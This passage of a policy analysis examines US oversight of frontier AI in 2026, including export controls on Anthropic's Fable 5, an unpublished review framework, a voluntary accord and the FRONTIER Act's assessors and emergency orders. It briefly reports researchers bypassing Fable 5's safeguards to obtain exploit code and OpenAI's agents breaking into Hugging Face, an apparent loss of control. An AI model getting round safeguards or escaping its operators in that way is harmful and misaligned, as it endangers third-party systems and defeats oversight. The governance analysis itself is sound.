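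The order does not define "access", which could mean a login, a version without safeguards, or the weights. The only conditions it lists protect the developer: confidentiality, cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. The Congressional Research Service says participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming results, but they could decline to answer.

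Early access is meant to help with defense as well as evaluation. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defense tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If defenders get a powerful model a few weeks before everyone else, they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems first. This could help even if the government's tests found nothing.

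Section 3 ends with the clause that rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The clause limits only "this section", so it doesn't affect any power the government has under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer probably couldn't sue based on the clause alone.

Just Security argued that the president gave up nothing with the clause, since the order invokes no statute that could support a licensing system. That seems right, so the promise mostly describes the president's legal position.

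The Congressional Research Service said the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the danger. It also noted that the order relies on existing funds, so it's unclear who would pay for the testing.

### The 90-day draft

Trump had declined to sign an earlier version in May. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reported on May 20 that the draft had at least two parts, one on cybersecurity and one on covered frontier models.

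The draft very probably would not have made government review mandatory, though accounts disagree. The leaked text closely matched the order that Trump signed and already presented the review as voluntary. The main change shortened the window from 90 days to 30.

The cut to 30 days still matters because companies now release new models every few months, and a developer that waited 90 days could lose much of its lead over competitors. A shorter window gives developers less reason to refuse, which is important because participation is voluntary. But 30 days may not be enough for testers who have to build new tasks for a new kind of capability.

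### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department required a license for foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The Congressional Research Service simplifies this slightly when it says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.

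Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong restrictions on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work, with fewer restrictions.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards (Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick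 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws. It later tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack.

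Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government published no comparable evidence. The public evidence favors Anthropic's argument about this bypass, though officials may have had classified reasons to worry about the model.

### Export control as the legal basis

The Commerce Department's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act, not Executive Order 14409. Lawyers had suspected this and could confirm it after Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. It was an "is informed" letter, the kind of private license demand the department had often sent to chip exporters. Officials can send one without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

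Lawyers had several doubts about whether the law applied that broadly. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China. But the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries and did not identify the military-intelligence use.

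It's also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release.

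The department could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Rozenshtein doubts this argument would succeed, because the same regulations don't treat the finished, machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original from it. He adds that the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access within export law, presumably because existing law did not clearly cover it.

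The government had a stronger argument for requiring a license before Anthropic's foreign employees handled the weights, which are a technology in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein also thinks some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained the information someone needed to build a cyber weapon. He calls the legal framework at least facially plausible. But a ban on every foreign user would then rest on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

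Someone sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left little reason for a court to decide the case.

In a letter of June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also asked which tests the decision was based on, whether the department had applied the same standard to other models, and whether it had followed the Act's consultation process for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI, not BIS, was the part of the department that assessed models.

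### What the suspension did for government access

Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI institute, several private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The bypass that alarmed officials came from Amazon, after the release. Early access therefore did not catch the problem or settle whether the model was safe enough to sell. This isn't surprising, because testing can't prove that no flaws remain.

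On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026), and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old ones too, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline.

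Anthropic also made new commitments. When a model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards so that they can run their own tests before a broad release. It will assign technical staff to help them and set aside computing power for government research. It will also tell officials about serious bypasses of the safeguards and let them test the fixes.

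This is more than any state law gives officials, and more specific than anything in section 3. The government got it without a statute, from Anthropic, which had just lost its two newest products for 18 days. But Anthropic still decides which models qualify and can presumably change its mind.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on August 3 but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials presented the framework to invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

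Even the companies don't have a copy of the final document. They had seen a draft and sent back edits, but officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final version, so they have been relying largely on memory (Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026)). People briefed on the meetings described some of the document to reporters.

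The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition (Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). Companies can submit such models voluntarily, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. The framework also provides that nothing in it restricts open models after developers release them (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). It has no process for public incident reporting, an omission that drew more attention after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

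The exclusion of open models is the strangest part, because early access is most valuable when a developer is about to publish the weights. Excluding Chinese developers makes some sense, since they were never likely to submit their models to the NSA. But the exclusion apparently also covers American companies that plan to publish their weights, and officials could ask them for early access as easily as they ask OpenAI.

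Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor reported industry concern that companies the White House hadn't briefed would not opt in, because they knew too little about what they would be joining. The government has a good reason to classify its test questions, since a developer could train a model to do well on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the length of a review or the list of possible outcomes. De Mooy draws a comparison with export rules for encryption and computing hardware, which have long had public thresholds, so companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

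### Voluntary, or a license in all but name?

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in October by the legal site Lawfare. Conner made the case more fully in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. In Conner's view, the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, as a licensing authority does.

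The main evidence besides Anthropic's suspension is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. OpenAI had agreed to wait, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products after refusing a similar request.

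At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next company to come forward if the process was voluntary. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose developer doesn't follow the order's process, and that the industry now knows this. His answer makes it hard to describe the process as purely voluntary.

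The criticism comes from both the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. R Street's Adam Thierer told Semafor that the administration was heading for a closed-door licensing regime "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

The case for calling it voluntary is mostly legal. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule and owes no fine. De Mooy, who is very critical of the framework, agrees that it gives the government no statutory authority to force companies to hand over their models. An export letter is also an awkward substitute for a license, because it restricts foreigners, and a company that can verify its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans. A developer with enough money and patience could challenge the letter in court, where the government might well lose.

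Both descriptions are partly right. For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the administration controlled when two leading companies could release their best models. Conner's term describes that control well, but it describes government access to models less well. Anthropic had already let the government test its model when it got into trouble for keeping it on the market, and OpenAI agreed to delay a release. Neither case shows what would happen to a company that refused to let officials test its model. Kessler's remark suggests that such a company might also receive a letter, but he did not say so directly.

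This kind of pressure also gives officials less access than a legal duty would. A company that feels threatened will probably agree to some testing, but it can still negotiate over how long the tests last and whether the testers get a version of the model without safeguards. A law could set these terms in advance.

Companies also lose the published criteria, deadline and appeal that a real licensing law would normally provide. De Mooy proposes that companies be free to release a model once the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. Nothing public indicates that the framework works this way. Around 100 organizations had early access to restricted models by August, and the government had not published its criteria for choosing them. Conner worries that an administration could use this discretion to favor its political allies or companies in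 which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a restriction that would matter to the UK institute that helped test Fable 5.

Anthropic, the company that suffered most from the government's improvised approach, thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Just Security argued in June, about the Commerce Department's letter, that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI, it may be left with only one-off private orders.

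### The accord of September 29

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a further set of voluntary commitments. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that it is not legally binding.

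The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In outline, they are:

- internal controls on how the company builds and runs its models
- internal audits
- audits by an outside firm
- oversight by the company's board

None of the four mentions government testers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since the auditor comes from outside the company, though the company chooses and pays the auditor. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. That would presumably require a statute.

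Voluntary agreements can also cover companies unevenly. Microsoft had a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, though neither was among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. A developer can therefore accept one kind of scrutiny and avoid another, which it couldn't do under a law that covered every developer above a threshold.

In early December the president's AI task force set dates for carrying out the accord. The six companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The companies' boards are also to conduct reviews in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

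So the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards for their controls are due. This needn't be a problem if the auditors spend January learning how the companies work. But the contract usually sets the scope of an audit, so a company that signs in December could fix that scope before anyone has settled what good controls look like.

The accord's advantage over the Illinois law is speed. Its auditors should be in place in 2027, while Illinois won't require an audit until 2028. But a company that missed the Illinois deadline would face a fine of up to $1 million, while one that broke the accord would face only embarrassment and the White House's displeasure. After June 2026, companies may fear that displeasure more than the fine.

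How much the government learns depends a lot on who receives the auditors' reports. If only the company's board does, officials will learn only what the company chooses to pass on. If the task force receives them in full, it would see more than Illinois's Attorney General will, because Illinois lets developers redact the report first.

### What an outside auditor might see

When a company consents to an audit, the auditor sees what its contract allows. In the narrowest audit, the auditor would read the company's safety policies and confirm that someone signed the right forms. A much deeper audit already exists at Anthropic.

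On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they publish but can't veto their reports. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Access like an employee's is valuable because it extends beyond the documents that the company prepares for outsiders. An auditor who receives a file of test results can judge only the tests in it. Someone who works inside the company has a much better chance of hearing about a test that went badly and isn't in the file, or about a model that staff are using months before its release. Six people can choose what to examine, though they can't follow everything at a large company.

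OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreed scope is a more serious limit than redaction, because readers can usually see that a company has redacted a passage but may not know which questions the assessors could not ask.

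These assessors might be good candidates for the accord's external auditors, but evaluating a model and auditing a company are different jobs. METR specializes in assessing what models can do and whether a developer could lose control of them. An auditor would also have to check routine matters, such as whether the company keeps proper records and whether its safety team has authority to delay a release. A large accounting firm would find that easier but would probably struggle to judge a test for bioweapons knowledge.

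Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large American banks for much of the year. The comparison fits the depth of access, but bank examiners are government employees. They report to a regulator that can order the bank to change, and the bank can't remove them. METR has no such powers and works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Federal officials will learn what it finds mainly from what it publishes.

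## The FRONTIER Act: licensed private assessors and emergency orders

Unlike the White House accord, the FRONTIER Act would legally require outside checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. A federally licensed private assessor would examine each of the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model in an emergency. Federal officials would still have no right to test a model themselves.

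The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan had recorded no further action by September. It will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In early June the same two sponsors had released a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

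Most of the criticism concerned preemption. The draft would have displaced state laws on AI model development, for three years according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the new bill.

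Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill. Its preemption clause covers only state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but it has no expiry date.

The draft had also given CAISI a role in the licensing system and $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029. The bill leaves CAISI out and creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint.

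The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary. That includes employees, but nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing them for it. California's protections might survive, since the preemption clause doesn't mention whistleblowers, but they cover only some employees.

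The changes won over several critics. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", described the bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill because its preemption is narrower.

### Three tiers of developer

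The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The dollar figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
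| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework; annual third-party audit; registration; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Much of this resembles the state laws, but the federal government would learn more than the states do. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, while California, New York and Illinois don't set any. A framework would have to explain how the developer uses outsiders to assess its models' risks, so the minimum requirements could conceivably include some independent testing.

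Developers would also have to report any theft of model weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would almost certainly have qualified. Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, said that week's escape was the sort of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

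The bill would also require a developer that redacts a published document to send the Under Secretary the full version. On a plain reading, this covers the annual audit report, which Illinois officials will see only with redactions. But two other clauses in the House text have the Under Secretary receive a redacted version of the audit report. Congress would need to resolve this conflict, because a developer would surely rely on the clauses that let it redact.

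King objects that a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A research company that spends well over $10 billion before it has much to sell would therefore escape the IVO, and might escape the audit too. For example, a lab that had spent $12 billion and earned $30 million would be in the lowest tier, below a company that had spent $1.2 billion and earned $60 million. King would count a developer as very large if it met either threshold.

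Representative Scott Franklin, another cosponsor, defends the tiers as a way to spare startups from red tape. That is a good reason to exempt companies that spend little on AI, but a poor one to exempt a company that has spent $12 billion, because a model can be dangerous before it makes any money.

King also objects that the Under Secretary could never lower the 10^26 threshold. King would allow changes in both directions and, preferably, also cover models that score high on certain benchmarks. The benchmark test would catch efficient models, but the developer might be the only one able to run the benchmarks before release, and it would have an obvious reason not to run them.

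### What an IVO would do

To get a license, an organization would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its benchmarks, its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would make sure developers fix problems. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Each very large developer would then choose and hire a licensed IVO.

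The IVO would judge whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This could be a very lenient standard. For example, a model that would probably bring $20 billion in benefits would easily pass despite a one in a thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage, because the expected damage is only $100 million. An IVO could give more weight to rare disasters, and the Under Secretary might issue rules telling it to, but the bill doesn't require it.

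The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the IVO could access the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems "at any time". But the bill itself requires "timely access upon request", which leaves some room for delay. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect its secrets, and the IVO would have to disclose any material limit on what it saw. A developer that refused access could owe up to $1 million a day.

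The IVO would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to address any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was enough. The Under Secretary would receive this opinion within 30 days of the developer getting the report. If new information or a new model ability undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to file an extra report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

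The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to fix what the IVO finds. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but this instruction is in the licensing part and may concern only the IVOs' own failings. The IVO also can't block a release. A developer could openly reject its advice and launch the model, as long as it answered on time and the Secretary didn't intervene.

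The duty to hire an IVO would start a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with capacity to take a client. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the licensing rules, and if that took the full 180 days, the duty couldn't start until about a year and a half after enactment. The duty would never start if no organization qualified.

### Could an IVO test the model?

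The bill probably entitles an IVO to test the model itself, although it never says so directly. A model is a "system" in the ordinary sense, and the IVO is entitled to whatever is reasonably necessary for its assessment. The IVO must also have approved benchmarks and technical methods, which would be of limited use if it could only read files. It is also hard to judge whether safeguards work without trying to get past them.

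A developer that wanted to prevent testing could point to the preemption clause, which lists "access to an AI model, model weights, training data, source code" among the things a state may not require for an audit. The drafters did not use the same words for IVOs, so the developer could argue that "systems" means its computer systems and internal controls. This argument seems weaker, because the same clause treats access to a model as a normal part of auditing and verification. The Under Secretary could largely settle the matter by making tests a minimum requirement for every assessment.

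The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This might be the bill's most important provision for government access. The Under Secretary could require either the developer to obtain the assessment or "a licensed IVO" to prepare it, and the bill doesn't explicitly require this to be the IVO the developer hired. If the Under Secretary could choose a different one, this would effectively be compelled testing. The developer would argue that the provision means the IVO it hired, because the rest of the section is about that IVO, and a court might well agree.

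### Should developers choose their own assessors?

The theory behind licensed private assessors is that a government can set safety goals without knowing the best way to check that they are met. King traces it to an April 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which licensed private regulators compete to meet the government's objectives. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued in a paper on the June draft that private organizations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same technology as the labs. Fathom, a nonprofit that helped develop the idea and takes no corporate donations, welcomed the bill.

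Developers hire the IVOs that assess them, and a developer with something to hide would want a lenient one. Because an IVO would have only a handful of possible clients, it might struggle to survive if it lost one over a harsh report. King argues that competition will reward good work because no developer wants an IVO that is slow, incompetent or expensive, but these are reasons to pick a fast and cheap IVO, not necessarily a rigorous one. The bill bars annual auditors from taking fees that depend on their findings. It has no such ban for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules.

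Supporters can answer that the license matters more to an IVO than any single client. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the IVO verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. The Under Secretary could also order a second assessment to check the first. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

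These are serious safeguards, but revocation works only if someone discovers that an IVO was too lenient. Without government tests, that might be another IVO or, in the worst case, the victims of an accident. The victims would have little recourse against the IVO, because the bill makes it immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Without some immunity, presumably few organizations would take the job and risk being sued over a billion-dollar disaster, but immunity also removes one of an inspector's usual reasons to be careful.

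A simpler fix would be for the Under Secretary to assign an IVO to each developer and charge the developer a fee. The IVO would then have less to gain from pleasing the company. However, this would remove some of the competition that the theory relies on, and a badly run Commerce Department might make poor assignments.

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported the parts of the bill requiring independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI had not previously backed a federal mandate of this kind. CBS News did not describe this support as covering the bill's emergency powers.

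### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover all three tiers. An order would go through up to five steps.

1. **Preliminary determination.** The Secretary decides that there seems to be such a risk, after consulting the Under Secretary, whose agreement isn't necessary. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time.

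2. **Provisional order.** The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It must give its preliminary basis, the restrictions, and the criteria for lifting them. It can stop a model altogether or only for certain users or purposes. Unless it provides otherwise, it also covers modified copies and later models trained substantially on the original's output.

3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show the developer the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, also decides who wins.

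4. **Final order.** The Secretary must now make a full written finding, with facts and reasons, while the provisional order is still in force. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

5. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

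Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. A person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The Secretary would have to act quickly. If a developer asked for a hearing the day after it received the order, the Secretary would have to decide by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse within a week of the decision unless a final order replaced it. The Secretary also couldn't issue a second provisional order based on the same facts.

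The developer's main disadvantage is that no court could review the evidence before a final order. One official's decision could cost the developer its best product for up to 45 days, and during that time it could bring only a constitutional claim in court. If the Secretary let the order lapse, a court might never review the evidence. Congress would at least get a copy of every order within three days.

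The word "imminent" may also limit the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a disaster. So a risk that exists today could count as imminent even if the disaster were years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" pointless.

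### How would the Secretary know?

Before making the full finding, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods that the Secretary has published. But the bill gives the Secretary no way to obtain the model in order to apply those methods. If the model is on the market, officials can buy access, with the safeguards in place. If it is unreleased, they would need someone else's results or the developer's consent, perhaps through its agreement with CAISI. A Secretary who never published any methods wouldn't have to prepare an assessment, which creates a bad incentive not to publish them.

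Even without testing, the Secretary would have fairly good information about a very large developer from the IVO's reports, 72-hour warnings and supporting materials. The Under Secretary could demand the supporting materials in full and, after an incident, order another assessment. The information would be weakest for a new model that appears between reports. The bill doesn't expressly require a developer to tell its IVO when it has trained a new model, so the IVO would have to keep asking.

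The Secretary would know much less about smaller developers. A large developer's auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework and has no duty to warn of an imminent risk. Developers in the lowest tier have no auditor, so the Secretary would depend on their incident reports, tips from the public, and intelligence. The lab that spent $12 billion before earning much would be in this tier. The Secretary could shut down its model but might not know of a reason to do so.

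An emergency order could give the government access to a model, because the Secretary sets the criteria for lifting the order. The Secretary could require that government testers first try and fail to bypass the safeguards. The developer could refuse, but its model would stay offline while the order lasted. Something similar happened in June 2026, when Anthropic's models returned after the company had made a new filter and CAISI had tested it. Testing done under an order would come too late to inform the decision to issue it, which is where testing would be most useful.

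### The only federal route

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

This looks like a response to the Commerce Department's export-control letter to Anthropic. Under the bill, the department could have acted just as fast, but it would have had to tell Anthropic what the concern was and what the company had to do to get its models back. Anthropic could also have demanded the evidence at a hearing. It would not have reached a court any sooner, since the episode lasted only 18 days.

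Anthropic might not have won the hearing, either. It argued that other models could find the same software flaws, but the bill excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form only if the source isn't a foundation model.

The clause also has a large gap because it applies only when the government acts, at least in substantial part, on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited foreign policy or a lesser security concern could still try an export letter, with no hearing or deadline. A developer would have more protection against an order based on a possible catastrophe than against one based on something less serious. Courts could look past the official reason, but that takes time, and a developer whose model is offline needs a quick decision.

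On the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill with another way to stop a model. The most powerful models would need a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents to cover. Companies could be fined up to $2 million a day for having no working switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, so the two bills could complement each other. But if Congress passed both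 as they stand, the exclusivity clause would probably block Homeland Security from acting on a catastrophic risk, unless the Lieu-Moran bill expressly referred to section 8.

### What the states would lose and gain

The preemption clause would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas it covers. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as its targets. A state might argue that duties already in force before the bill passed aren't "new", but the ban on enforcement suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws too. They could avoid litigation over this by naming those laws in the bill.

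The clause would also bar states from requiring a developer to give outsiders access to its model or weights for an evaluation of catastrophic risk. That would block mandatory independent testing of the kind that California's Government Operations Agency has recommended. A state could perhaps still forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, since safety standards aren't among the three areas, but it couldn't require anyone outside the company to check whether the model met the standard.

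In return, every state's attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use that developers send to the Under Secretary. They could also sue for the federal penalties and receive the IVOs' reports, though it's unclear whether those would be redacted. Trahan's office defended a similar arrangement in the draft as keeping the federal government from being a single point of failure. The great majority of states have no frontier AI law, so this would be a clear gain for them. California would get more information than SB 53 provides but would lose control over the rules.

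The timing is harder to defend, because the preemption clause has no starting date and would apply as soon as the bill became law. Federal incident reporting could take another six months to set up, the frameworks and annual audits a year, and the IVOs at least a year and a half if the Under Secretary used all the time allowed for the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June, in comments on a separate federal blueprint, that Congress might remove state law before the assessors and test methods meant to replace it exist. Delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty begins would solve most of the problem.

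## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and other proposals for mandatory federal testing

Under the FRONTIER Act, private assessors would examine the largest developers. Several senators want the government to have access to the models instead, even without the developer's consent. The most far-reaching proposal is S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would entitle the Energy Department to a model's weights, code and training data. It would not let officials block a release based on their test results, though some press coverage could give that impression.

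### From licenses to a take-home test

Hawley and Blumenthal's first proposal, a short framework published in September 2023, would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with and get a license from a new, independent oversight body. To hold a license, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report incidents, and the body could audit applicants. The framework was an outline rather than a bill, so it didn't specify whether an audit would include government tests, or whether a company would lose its license after a bad result.

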